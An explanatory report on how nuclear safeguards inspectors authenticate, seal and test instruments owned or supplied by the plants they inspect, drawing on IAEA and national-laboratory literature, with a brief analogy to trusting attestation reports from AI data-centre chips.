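# How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment they do not control, and what it implies for evidence from AI chips

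## What nuclear inspectors measure, and who owns the instruments

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records by which an international body checks that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The main body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own safeguards inspectorate, which works inside the European Union. Both rely on scales, radiation detectors, tank gauges and cameras. At many plants, the company under inspection built or owns some of these instruments, or uses the same data. Inspectors therefore need grounds for trusting equipment they do not fully control, a problem they have faced since they first entered a plant that separates plutonium.

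### West Valley, 1967

That plant stood near West Valley, New York, about forty-five miles south of Buffalo. Its owner, Nuclear Fuel Services, had begun reprocessing there in April 1966. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel and extracted the plutonium chemically, in cells behind concrete walls five feet thick. The IAEA was interested in fuel from the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which the United States had voluntarily opened to inspection and which produced about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards*, published at the time, lists a team of eleven staff from nine countries, while *International Inspections in the U.S.* (Downing, 1968) counts ten inspectors.

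Accounts also differ on the date of the first inspection. Inspectors were on site from 27 July to 23 September 1967, according to *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*, which Sharpe (1968) wrote for the IAEA the following year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) is therefore wrong to place the first inspection in 1969.

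According to Sharpe, the team wanted independently verified figures for the material entering the plant, leaving it and going to waste. It also wanted to be sure that all the fuel went into the process and that no plutonium left by an unofficial route. Plant staff measured the volume of liquid in a tank with a water manometer, a tube in which the height of a water column shows pressure and hence depth. Ehinger and Johnson write that the inspectors mostly watched such measurements and wrote down "independent" readings from the operator's instruments. Ehinger and Johnson's quotation marks are fair, because an inspector who copies a figure from the plant's manometer has independently recorded what it showed but still relies on the plant's instrument for the amount of liquid in the tank.

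The practice came from commerce. Electricity companies that sent fuel to West Valley often hired agents to witness the important measurements, because the financial settlement depended on how much material the plant recovered. IAEA inspectors adopted much of the agents' routine. Later, the agents began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA eventually did the same. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from West Valley that inspectors needed more measurements of their own, and add that getting them took many years of development.

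### Who does what

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The operator, the company that runs the plant, measures its material, keeps a ledger and periodically takes a physical inventory. A state authority, usually a government office, collects the operators' figures and sends them to the IAEA. These reports make up most of the state's declaration of what it holds and does, and the IAEA's job is to verify that declaration. Euratom inspects plants in the European Union under its own powers and also acts as the regional equivalent of a state authority in dealing with the IAEA. Since 1992 the two have had an agreement to use common equipment and schedule inspections together.

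The IAEA (2022) says in its *Safeguards Glossary* that it cannot offer absolute assurance, and that it aims for credible assurance and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. It mainly wants to detect diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. It measures material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a bomb might be made: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready could turn pure plutonium compounds, the product of a plant like West Valley, into metal weapon components in one to three weeks.

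### How inspectors verify a declaration

The basic method is accountancy, and it resembles a bank audit. For each area of a plant and each accounting period, the operator computes the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the inventory at the start, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the inventory the operator finds at the end. The bracket gives the amount that should be in the area. In a reactor store, where fuel comes in countable assemblies, the difference between the bracket and PE should be zero. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, which cannot be measured exactly, so some difference always remains.

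The glossary gives an expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent for closing a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. The small German plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, so 1 per cent of its annual output was about 3 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, against Karlsruhe's 30. At the same yield per tonne it would produce about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and 1 per cent of that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A product gauge that read 1 per cent low would leave that much plutonium out of the declared output each year, and the resulting gap would be no larger than the expected uncertainty. Inspectors respond partly by drawing balances more often. In 1991 they began using a faster form of accountancy at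 Tokai, Japan's earlier reprocessing plant, to evaluate a balance every month.

Inspectors test the operator's figures with measurements whose precision depends on what they are looking for. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels. Counting the items and checking a simple attribute, such as whether they emit radiation, will reveal that one is missing. Weighing an item or counting the neutrons and gamma rays it gives off, with an accuracy of a few per cent, can reveal that part of its contents has been removed. Detecting small amounts removed over a long period requires chemical analysis of samples in a laboratory, typically accurate to better than 1 per cent. Inspectors also watch the operator's staff calibrate their equipment, and may give them a reference standard of known content to check what value the operator's instrument gives.

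Inspectors cannot repeat these measurements every week, so they use seals and cameras to protect the results between visits. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that opening it leaves a sign. Cameras and radiation monitors record movements. If the seal is intact and the recordings are complete, inspectors have "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets them rely on the earlier measurement. In 2009 the IAEA had some 1,100 cameras in place and verified about 28,000 seals. If a seal is broken, inspectors may have to measure the material again, which is slow and expensive for both sides, although the break does not prove that anyone took anything.

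### Inspector-owned, operator-supplied and joint-use equipment

The inspectorate owns some of this equipment outright. IAEA inspectors carry handheld radiation detectors and laser rangefinders, and the agency installs its own detectors and cameras in plants, wired to sealed cabinets. But the agency does not completely control even the equipment it owns. In a guide for states on facilitating its inspections, the IAEA (2014) asks the plant to provide floor space, cabling, mains power with a backup and, where data go off-site, an internet connection.

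At the other extreme is operator-supplied equipment, which the operator built or owns and whose data the inspectorate uses. Examples are West Valley's manometers and the strip-chart recorders at Karlsruhe, which drew the level in each tank as a line on moving paper. Inspectors at Karlsruhe copied down events by hand from the charts of 25 selected tanks, and on several occasions used them to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had declared. Nobody had authenticated the recorders. Ehinger and Johnson defend the practice, arguing that a forger would have had to coordinate false traces on many machines by hand. That argument is reasonable for pen and paper, but it carries over poorly to a plant where one computer collects every reading, since a single change in software could adjust all of them consistently. Ehinger and Johnson also note that the old charts made Karlsruhe more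 transparent than its successors, because an inspector could see at a glance what the plant was doing, while inspectors at the later plants had to search databases.

Joint-use equipment serves the inspectorate and at least one other party under a formal agreement. Either side may own it. An operator or state authority may ask to share an instrument the IAEA has installed, or the IAEA may ask to use one of theirs. The categories therefore overlap, and a tank gauge that the operator bought can become joint-use equipment once the parties sign an arrangement and the IAEA authorizes the gauge for joint use. The 2014 guide also gives a smaller example, a handheld viewer for spent fuel that IAEA inspectors borrow from a state authority during a visit.

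### Why inspectors share instruments

In a reprocessing plant, there are strong practical reasons to use the operator's instruments. Radiation keeps people out of the cells where the material is, and a second set of sensors would require more maintenance visits, exposing workers to more radiation. Space is also taken up early, and Ehinger and Johnson report from Tokai that adding data lines for inspectors is nearly impossible once a plant is complete. Between 1988 and 1992, LASCAR, a forum of more than fifty experts, considered how to safeguard large reprocessing plants. It preferred independent instruments but conceded that limited space and resources would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's, and it asked for proper authentication in those cases.

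Automation has the same effect. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) observes that as plants become larger and more automated, inspectors find it harder to enter them, and each visit is more disruptive because staff must leave their work to escort the inspectors. Equipment that runs unattended reduces the number of visits. If the plant and the IAEA share an unattended system, the plant also avoids a duplicate, and the IAEA can get data that would otherwise be unavailable to it.

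The law also favors sharing. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are based, obliges each state in paragraph 7 to maintain a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material. The IAEA explains in an article on this obligation that a national organization should, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards. Paragraph 31 then requires the agency to make full use of the state's system and "avoid duplication of the State's accounting and control activities". The 2014 guide describes joint use as consistent with this paragraph, not as required by it. Under the guide, sharing must not undermine independent verification, the data must be authenticated and reliable, and authentication should not cost more than the sharing saves.

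Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If an operator takes its declared figure from a tank gauge and an inspector checks it with the same gauge, the two figures will agree whether the gauge is right or wrong. Comparing them can expose a copying mistake or a false entry in the ledger, but not a gauge that is faulty or that the operator has altered. The IAEA has to allow for tampering. Its glossary lists false operating data among the ways of concealing a diversion, and its security reviews assume an operator who cheats with the state's help.

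Unauthenticated equipment is also a risk to honest operators. Tolk and colleagues point out that an error or someone else's tampering can put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diversion, with the cost and disruption that brings.

### Two meanings of authentication

Specialists use the word "authentication" for two different procedures. In one, inspectors examine an instrument to check that nobody has altered it since they last approved it. In the other, a device attaches a digital signature or similar code to each record, so that the recipient can tell where the record came from and whether anyone has changed it on the way. Tolk and colleagues call the cryptographic procedure "data authentication" and keep "authentication" for the whole process of establishing that a system can be trusted to reflect what happened in the plant. The rest of this report follows their usage.

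Each procedure fails without the other. The signing device signs whatever reaches it, so if a long unprotected cable connects it to the sensor, someone can feed a voltage into the cable and get a valid signature on a false reading. If an untouched, well-calibrated sensor sends unsigned records across the plant's network, anyone with access to the network can replace them.

Both procedures together can still miss something. At Karlsruhe the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples of dissolved fuel before analysing them. The filter removed undissolved particles, so the plutonium in them was not measured. The amounts were small, though experts still disagree about how small. Even with an unaltered laboratory instrument and a correctly signed result, the measurement would still have left out this plutonium. Inspectors could find the omission only by knowing how the plant handled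 its samples, which is why authentication in the broad sense covers the process around the instrument as well as the instrument itself.

AI regulators may soon face a version of this problem. Some data-centre chips that train and run AI models can produce an attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity, firmware or configuration. A regulator might want to use these reports as evidence of what a data centre is running, but would have to decide how far to trust them. The chipmaker designed the key that signs the report, the firmware that compiles it and the function that sends it, and the data centre's operator controls the building that houses the chip.

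## The rules for joint use and the adversary they assume

The IAEA's rules for sharing instruments are in Policy Paper 20, "Joint Use of Safeguards Equipment between the IAEA and an External ...", which came into force on 26 April 2006, according to Tolk and colleagues. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), presented at a workshop in Japan, explains how sharing works in practice. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA.

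The requirements seem to have changed little since then. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, still listed a written arrangement, an independent vulnerability assessment and approval by the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. That is fairly weak evidence, because they also worked at Sandia and took much of their material on sharing from the 2009 presentation. The IAEA's 2022 glossary is better evidence, as it includes the written arrangement and the vulnerability assessment and makes each particular case of sharing part of an instrument's authorization. Neither source mentions a revision of Policy Paper 20, although the IAEA could have reworded it and kept these requirements.

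### From design to signature

Ideally, approval begins before the instrument is built. Tolk and Zendel want the IAEA to take part while engineers are still designing the plant and the device, because adding security features later is expensive and may be impossible. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant whose builders ran long cables, without tamper-indicating conduit, from the sensors to the electronics that digitized their signals. The plant later had to install several hundred metres of conduit, with sealed junction boxes along the way. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have made much of that conduit unnecessary. An operator who offers the IAEA a gauge already in service can no longer make such changes cheaply.

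Experts then look for ways to defeat the instrument, in what the IAEA calls a vulnerability assessment. Accounts differ on who must do this. In 2008 Tolk and colleagues wrote that the IAEA required either a review by its own experts or an assessment by an outside party. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a 2017 Sandia paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes a review by an independent third party. Member states' support programmes develop equipment for the IAEA, and in this account the reviewers come from a different programme than the developers. The 2022 glossary allows a review by the IAEA, by external experts or by both, so an instrument can pass without any outsider having attacked it. Outside review matters because people who helped to design a device are likely to overlook the same weaknesses when they review it as when they designed it.

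Prototypes also go through trials at working plants. Before installing an unattended system, the IAEA typically runs it at headquarters for 90 days, about as long as it must work between inspectors' visits. The glossary requires the IAEA to validate the assembled system even if every component has passed separately. Haddal and colleagues report that authorization often takes several years.

A shared instrument needs a second vulnerability assessment, of the system as the parties will use it. Sharing can create weaknesses that did not exist when only inspectors saw the data. Tolk and Zendel give the example of a motion sensor that switches on a camera. If the operator can see the sensor's signal, it can learn how much movement the sensor ignores, and then move something slowly enough to avoid triggering the camera. The designers therefore have to disguise the signal. The partner can also learn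 from shared data when a device has failed, and so when nobody is watching.

A joint-use arrangement is a set of documents that specifies the procedures for the equipment and any extra measures needed to keep the IAEA's conclusions independent. Everyone who shares the instrument must be a party, which may include the operator, the state authority and a regional inspectorate such as Euratom. The Deputy Director General who heads the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and the approval covers only the uses it describes. If an operator and the IAEA share a tank gauge and the state authority later asks for the same data, the IAEA would have to treat the request as a new case.

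### An operator with a state behind it

Tolk and Zendel call the assumed attacker, an operator backed by its government, the "National Level Threat". The term covers a state authority that shares an instrument with the inspectors, as well as the company that runs the plant, because the inspectors are verifying the state's declaration.

This adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret cryptographic keys. It can probably get a copy of the device to practise on. It has a nation's computing power and expert hackers, who may know of unpublished operating-system flaws. It can make exact counterfeits of an enclosure, so it can replace one it damaged while breaking in. It can reach every cable and component outside the sealed enclosures, and it can tell from the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off when a measurement is taking place.

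Neither a confidential design nor an unusual cabinet protects against such an opponent. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The IAEA's version is harder to satisfy because an instrument has to protect a measurement as well as a message, and the adversary controls the room where the measurement takes place.

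That control may be the hardest part of the threat to counter. Tolk and Zendel assume that the adversary can influence a reading with shielding or radiation sources, including sophisticated ones built for the purpose, and has plenty of time on site to try them out. Suppose a detector estimates the plutonium in a canister by counting neutrons. An operator who has removed some of the plutonium could hide a neutron source beside the canister to make up the missing counts. The detector would be working correctly, its enclosure would be intact and the signature on its record would be valid, but the plutonium figure would be too high. Assessors who examined only the detector would miss this attack, so they also have to consider its surroundings in the plant and what else would reveal the extra source.

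Ordinary work can disturb a reading in much the same way. In its 2014 guide for states, the IAEA warns that a movable lead shield can block a radiation sensor and an overhead crane can block a camera's view. It asks operators to announce maintenance in advance, partly so that inspectors do not have to treat an innocent obstruction as an anomaly.

Tolk and Zendel's list mostly concerns attacks on equipment that is already in the plant. Haddal and colleagues look at the whole life of a device, including its design, manufacture and delivery. They note that owners usually regard a device as fairly safe while it is in use, because they control access to it. But safeguards equipment is used in a building that belongs to the party under inspection. An adversary could also act earlier, by influencing a designer, bribing someone at a factory or intercepting a shipment at customs. In one of their examples,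 the manufacturer has disabled a hardware feature only in software, and someone could later switch it back on without the user's knowledge.

Haddal and colleagues recommend leaving out unnecessary features such as Bluetooth and USB, auditing suppliers, and inspecting devices for parts that are not in the design. They also recommend that the recipient compute a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a value obtained from the vendor another way, such as by telephone. They discuss these risks in general terms and identify no actual flaw in IAEA equipment.

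These risks are greater when the operator supplies the equipment. Tolk and Zendel worry that an adversary might obtain a copy of the device, but the operator has had the original, possibly for years, before an inspector sees it. The operator may have built the device itself. If it bought the device, the manufacturer's contract is with the operator, and the IAEA may have no right to audit the factory. A vulnerability assessment can find that a design is sound, but inspectors still need to establish that the unit in the plant follows that design.

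### What the partner gives up

After authenticating a shared instrument, the IAEA seals it with either its own seals or common seals that it shares with the partner. From then on, the partner may open the instrument only with an IAEA inspector present, even if the partner bought it.

The operator may also have to wait for the data, because the IAEA generally holds back at least some readings until the operator has submitted its own figures. This prevents the operator from adjusting its figures to match the readings. The IAEA may never release some of the other readings. Tolk and colleagues concede that joint use may not be appropriate if the delay causes an operator significant problems. That probably excludes many of the instruments that control-room staff watch from minute to minute, unless the parties can safely give the operator a live reading.

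Finally, the partner can no longer patch or repair the instrument alone. The IAEA must approve every upgrade and software change, and its staff will usually carry it out. They also do all the maintenance on security-critical components, which are the hardware and software holding sensitive contents that the instrument's security depends on. The joint-use arrangement should specify who calibrates the instrument and who does other routine work. According to Tolk and colleagues, operators do not pay for the upkeep of security-critical components, but the 2014 guide says only that the parties coordinate maintenance schedules and costs.

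The restriction on patches makes sense because a partner free to install software could install a version that reports false values, but it also slows legitimate security fixes. According to the 2014 guide, IAEA systems commonly stay in the field unchanged for more than a decade. Haddal and colleagues doubt that equipment designed today will have the protection it needs in five to ten years, and the assumed adversary may be collecting unpublished flaws the whole time. They would repeat the vulnerability review after any modification, which is cautious but would slow each fix further. Tolk and colleagues would base the need for a new review on the size and complexity of the change. Their approach seems better for small security patches, because leaving a known flaw open for months could be riskier than relying on a brief check of the patch.

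### Three grades of reliance

An instrument that does not meet these conditions may still be useful to inspectors. Tolk and Zendel's presentation implies three degrees to which inspectors can rely on a reading.

An instrument in full joint use has met all the requirements, and the IAEA can base a safeguards conclusion on its data as it would with data from its own instrument.

In other cases the instrument fails a requirement, but the parties agree, case by case, on additional measures that make up for it. The 2014 guide mentions sealing part of a system and using standards to confirm its performance as possible measures. For instance, an inspector might seal the sensor of an operator's scale and test the scale with a certified weight at each visit. Whether that is enough depends on the original weakness. The weight will expose a scale that always reads low, but not software that detects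 the test and reports the correct weight only then. A scale with unprotected software would therefore need some other remedy, such as a separate record of the sensor's signal.

The lowest grade is for equipment that Tolk and Zendel call "non-trusted". The IAEA may check whether data from this equipment are consistent with its other information, but may not use them as proof of a quantity. The unauthenticated strip charts at Karlsruhe would belong in this grade. If an operator's tank levels contradict its declaration, inspectors have a reason to investigate, whoever controls the gauge. But agreement doesn't settle whether the declaration is true, because someone could have made the two match.

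Inspectors at Karlsruhe sometimes went beyond checking consistency and used the charts to resolve a discrepancy. When only an unauthenticated chart explains a mismatch, the conclusion that nothing is wrong depends on that chart. A strict reading of the rules would require inspectors to confirm the explanation some other way, perhaps by measuring the tank again.

An instrument can also lose its grade if someone compromises a security-critical component. According to the 2022 glossary, the IAEA can then no longer authenticate the information the equipment produces or use it for independent measurements. Tolk and colleagues want every system to have a plan for re-establishing its authenticity. Until the IAEA carries out that plan, the readings are presumably useful only for consistency checks.

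### "Why don't you trust us?"

Tolk and Zendel report that partners often find these limits frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. They reply that the trust these partners want would, in many cases, let them alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA could then no longer call its conclusion independent. They add that only a directive from the IAEA's Director General could authorize such trust, and that without one the agency must treat its partner as a potential adversary.

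They also address a common question, whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment or data. Without adequate protection, they write, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'." A partner may point to twenty years without an incident, but if the equipment could not have revealed tampering, that record would look the same whether or not the partner was honest. Even with well-protected equipment, inspectors can say only that they have detected no tampering. That answer is much more informative than "I don't know", provided that the protection would probably have revealed an attempt.

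The reply also explains why the IAEA assumes the worst of every partner, which lets it avoid accusing any particular one. If it relaxed its rules for partners it considered honest, it would have to decide which ones those were, and other governments would have little reason to accept its judgement.

The partners still have a case, because independence explains why restrictions exist but doesn't show that each one justifies the burden it imposes. When the IAEA seals a gauge that a plant needs and installs software on it, the operator, too, has to trust that the software will not stop production or create a hazard. The 2014 guide invites the operator to assess how equipment installed by the IAEA affects performance, safety and security. An operator should get the same opportunity before the IAEA patches a shared gauge.

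The most practical grievance is that repairs can take longer. A technician can replace an operator's own gauge overnight, but has to wait for an inspector if the gauge is under IAEA seal. According to the guide, components in the IAEA's unattended systems are typically designed to run for more than 150 months (over twelve years) between failures. At that rate, a plant with fifty such components could expect a failure about every three months, though many failures will not interrupt the data because there are duplicate sensors and backup batteries. The guide also reports that IAEA staff in Vienna can resolve most technical problems with remotely monitored systems. Tolk and colleagues suggest that operators allow secure remote access so that the IAEA can install patches without a visit.

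But remote access cannot replace a broken sensor, so the IAEA keeps spare parts in Vienna and its regional offices. Many operators with a lot of IAEA equipment also provide a sealed store for parts on site. Even then, someone with the authority to fit the parts has to get there, and some equipment has to go back to Vienna for repair. Tolk and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but do not estimate what a day of lost production would cost. An operator would want the joint-use arrangement to include a promised response time and agreed terms for running the plant until the equipment is fixed.

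The issue is likely to come up at the plants that will pack spent reactor fuel into canisters for permanent burial. Once a canister is underground, nobody can measure the fuel again, so inspectors need a continuous record of every fuel assembly up to that point. Finch and colleagues propose that the IAEA and the operator share data from the operator's hoists, cranes and transporters, using Sweden's design as their example. The data would show how much weight each machine was carrying and where, and a change in weight would show when it picked up or put down an assembly. Finch and colleagues expect few objections about confidentiality, since weights and movements are unlikely to be sensitive.

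But a crane is also production machinery, and if its weighing sensor failed under seal, the operator might have to stop moving fuel until an inspector arrived. Giving the IAEA a separate sealed sensor and leaving the rest of the crane to the operator would reduce that risk, but someone would have to pay for the kind of duplicate equipment that joint use is supposed to avoid.

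## Checking and sealing an instrument someone else built

Sealing a crane's weighing sensor preserves any fault or alteration already inside it, so inspectors must first check that the particular unit follows its approved design and gives correct readings.

Hatcher, Hsue and Russo of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (1982) when the IAEA had recently begun to study whether it could use instruments that plants ran themselves. They found that by 1981 specialists had published work on choosing genuine samples and on protecting the results, but almost nothing on verifying the measurement in between. They described two approaches, which they called external and internal authentication.

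### Remeasuring the material or testing the instrument

External authentication lets inspectors check an instrument's results without understanding how it works. The operator measures a set of samples, and the inspectors take a copy of the results before choosing some of the samples at random. They measure those again with their own portable equipment or at the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. Hatcher and colleagues compare this with customs officers, who let travellers declare their goods and then search a few at random. The second measurement can expose any method of tampering, provided it changed the results for the chosen samples.

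This approach fails if the samples cannot leave the plant and no portable instrument suits them. Its sensitivity also depends on how the second measurement is made, since a portable detector would probably miss a 1 per cent bias that the laboratory could find.

In internal authentication, inspectors test the instrument itself, usually with reference standards that the IAEA has verified and keeps under its control. Like a certified weight on an operator's scale, a standard will expose an instrument that always reads low, but not one rigged to read correctly only during tests. Hatcher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to rule out such tampering before they calibrate anything, because until then a good calibration is weak evidence that the instrument can be trusted.

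Hatcher and colleagues considered disguising the standard so that nobody could tell it from ordinary material until the measurement was over. They found the idea appealing but hard to carry out, because inspectors would have to be sure that the operator had no covert way of recognizing the standard.

Another test, which they call "add-a-gram", is to measure an unknown sample and then measure it again together with a standard. Suppose the sample contains 100 grams of plutonium, the standard contains 20 grams, and the instrument reads 10 per cent low. The two readings will be 90 and 108 grams. The difference is 18 grams instead of 20, so the inspectors know something is wrong. But if the instrument always subtracts 10 grams, the readings will be 90 and 110, and the test will miss the error because the difference is still 20.

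Hatcher and colleagues concluded that three techniques work for the widest range of instruments: looking inside, sealing, and replacing a component with one that the IAEA has kept in its custody. Inspectors can look at a simple part that is easy to see, and seal a part that is hard to reach and rarely needs repair. For a complicated part that technicians often need to reach, a replacement may be best. Software is a good candidate for replacement because installing a trusted copy is generally easier than inspecting the operator's.

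They also point out that a strange reading is more likely to come from a broken instrument or a procedural mistake than from tampering. They would start with the operator's own quality checks, which can remove most ordinary errors but are unlikely to catch a sophisticated cheat.

### Comparing the hardware with its drawings

*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) gives the most demanding account of what it takes to look inside an instrument. The paper came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and was about equipment that Russia was to build, without the inspectors' involvement, for a store of weapons plutonium at Mayak.

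The guidelines call for the builder to supply circuit diagrams, board layouts, a list of every part and the production runs the parts came from. Inspectors would photograph both sides of each circuit board and compare the photographs with the drawings. Boards with only two conducting layers are preferable because they have no hidden wiring in the middle. Inspectors would also compile the builder's source code themselves and require the result to match the installed program exactly. If someone had added a secret function, either the two programs would differ or the function would be in the source code, where a careful reader might find it.

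This comparison can show that a unit departs from its documents, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the documents, because a unit built with that flaw will match them. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to understand the design well enough to recognize it. Geelhood and colleagues therefore want instruments with as few functions as possible. They consider Microsoft Windows far too complex to authenticate and would prefer a measuring program that runs without any operating system.

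Chips are harder to check than boards. Geelhood and colleagues warn that two custom chips can look identical but do different things, and that inspectors may have no way to read what a manufacturer has built into one. They recommend programmable chips whose contents inspectors can read and compare with a reference copy.

Inspectors need both visual checks and tests with radioactive sources. A source test can show that the instrument works under the test conditions, but Geelhood and colleagues note that it would not reveal a hidden feature that stays dormant until someone sends it a signal. A visual check may miss a detector that has gone out of adjustment, which a source test would expose at once.

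Authenticating a measuring system is expensive. But Geelhood and colleagues write that if inspectors cannot establish that the system is credible, they are relying on the host's declaration about the machine, and it would be cheaper to accept the host's declaration about the plutonium instead.

### Seals, enclosures and conduit

All these checks show the instrument's condition on the day of the visit. To rely on them later, inspectors must be able to tell whether anyone has opened the instrument since.

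According to Geelhood and colleagues, a seal must be unique, so that nobody can substitute another, and it must show when someone has broken it. No seal has either property perfectly. Testers in US laboratories had defeated seals, and Geelhood and colleagues knew of none that was impossible to defeat. They think inspectors should make the seals, guard them before use and take them home afterwards for examination, because this makes a seal much harder to defeat. They regard an inspection as unfinished until a laboratory has examined the removed seals. A seal supplied by the inspected state would be of little value against that state, which could easily obtain an identical one.

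The IAEA examines most of its seals after removing them. In 2009 its inspectors detached and checked 19,662 seals and verified another 8,532 in place, according to the IAEA handbook on safeguards equipment. A critique published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, says the agency's metal cup seal was developed for domestic use in the United States. Staff at US national laboratories say it was modified before the IAEA adopted it, but the critique calls the changes very minor. The seal's origin matters because a domestic seal mainly has to stop a dishonest employee, while the IAEA assumes that the operator can use a state's workshops.

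A seal on the door is also useless if someone can get in through the back of the cabinet. The whole housing must be a tamper-indicating enclosure, with surfaces that would show a hole or a repair. Tolk and colleagues would put every sensor, every stored cryptographic key and every cabinet that handles unsigned data inside such an enclosure. Cables that carry raw signals need tamper-indicating conduit. Equipment in storage or in transit needs the same protection, and an ordinary locked cabinet is not enough.

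Tolk and colleagues call for both systematic and random inspection of every protective surface, including those that an inspector can reach only from scaffolding. At the plant that had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit, inspectors therefore had more to examine after installation. The plant also needed junction boxes, because workers can pull a cable through only a limited length of conduit, and each box added a seal for inspectors to check on later visits.

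Active tamper detection, in which an electronic circuit continuously monitors the enclosure and records any intrusion, can reduce this work. Tolk and colleagues suggest that with several good layers of active detection, inspectors may need to examine the surfaces only when something looks wrong. But the circuit needs power and can fail, so inspectors have to decide in advance how to treat a gap in its record.

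Electronic seals work in a similar way. *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators* (Mangan, Drayer and colleagues, 1990) considers letting operators remove some IAEA seals themselves. If a seal records the date and time of its removal, an inspector might not have to be present when a sealed shipment arrives. The proposal covers only shipments of material. Extending it to instruments would be riskier, because an electronic seal can show when a technician opened a gauge but not what the technician did inside.

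### The Fast Critical Assembly

By the late 1980s, some operators were offering the IAEA whole surveillance systems, which had too many parts for inspectors to seal each one. *Use of Operator-provided, Installed C/S Equipment in IAEA Safeguards* (Gaertner, Yellin and Shea, 1987) explains why the agency considered accepting them. ("C/S" stands for containment and surveillance, which mostly means seals and cameras.) Radiation and automation were again part of the reason, and the IAEA's standard equipment also could not perform the combined functions that newer plants required.

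One of the first such systems was at the Fast Critical Assembly in Tokai-mura, a research reactor belonging to the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute (JAERI). JAERI had developed a portal monitor for the entrance and a penetration monitor for other openings. Both had sensors connected to a computer, and the IAEA wanted to be sure the records were true.

Rundquist and Watkins of the IAEA judged in *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System* (1987) that the traditional method, giving every component credible protection against tampering, would be prohibitively expensive. They considered five other measures. Inspectors could examine the installation, check the software, authenticate the video, and attach the agency's own recorder to the sensor contacts. They could also trigger the operator's sensors at random times and see whether the system recorded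 the events. Rundquist and Watkins emphasized this last measure, which they called "active authentication", and valued it because a single test could check the entire chain from the sensor to the final record.

If a test event is missing from the operator's record, inspectors learn, without opening anything, that something between the sensor and the record has failed. But a system can pass every test and still miss events at other times. A system that ignored a tenth of all events at random would pass ten tests in a row about 35 per cent of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Even fifty tests would prove little if the system could distinguish a test from a real event. A simulated signal may also leave part of the sensor untested, since no person or fuel has gone through the door.

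The IAEA also had to avoid disturbing the reactor's work. In *The Authentication Approach for the Fast Critical Assembly (FCA) Containment and Surveillance*, Watkins (1988) called this a major challenge. Watkins expected to begin with more features than necessary and keep only those that proved useful in the field.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Action Sheet 4*, part of a research agreement with JAERI, sets out the division of labor. Sandia would design and build "authentication controllers" for the two monitors. JAERI would install them with help from Sandia, the IAEA and Japan's Science and Technology Agency, and Sandia would check the installation. JAERI would also pay Sandia $270,000 for its work. Because the inspected party was paying for and installing the inspectors' safeguard, the check after installation was essential, though the controllers could still be trustworthy.

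*Authentication system for the JAERI Fast Critical Facility Advanced Containment and Surveillance* (1992) reports that the system was installed in November 1991 and that a three-month field test began the next month. Between inspections, the controllers collected data and tested the sensors at random. Their clocks were synchronized with the clock of JAERI's system so that inspectors could match the two records event by event. At each visit, an inspector copied the controllers' data to a portable computer and printed them for comparison. The action sheet had called for automatic comparison, but at least part of the work seems to have remained manual.

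A nearby plant, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, had taken a similar approach slightly earlier. Its operator had designed its own surveillance system and asked Sandia for ways to authenticate it. *Authentication Equipment for the Advanced C/S Systems* (Drayer, Johnson and Seya) describes equipment for the three options the operator chose, including authenticated video and an event logger. Sandia's equipment was installed in the early summer of 1989, according to *Performance of prototype authentication equipment for A C/S system* (1990).

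In both cases the designers added a smaller system to monitor a larger one. The controllers still needed protection, but protecting a few boxes is much easier than protecting every sensor, cable and computer in the building.

### When inspectors may not look inside

The Japanese operators let outsiders examine their equipment, but the states inspected under the Trilateral Initiative could not allow that once the equipment was in use. The IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on the initiative from 1996 to 2002, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*, a seminar summary from a Vienna research centre. They wanted a way for the IAEA to verify plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programs, some of it still in the form of warhead components.

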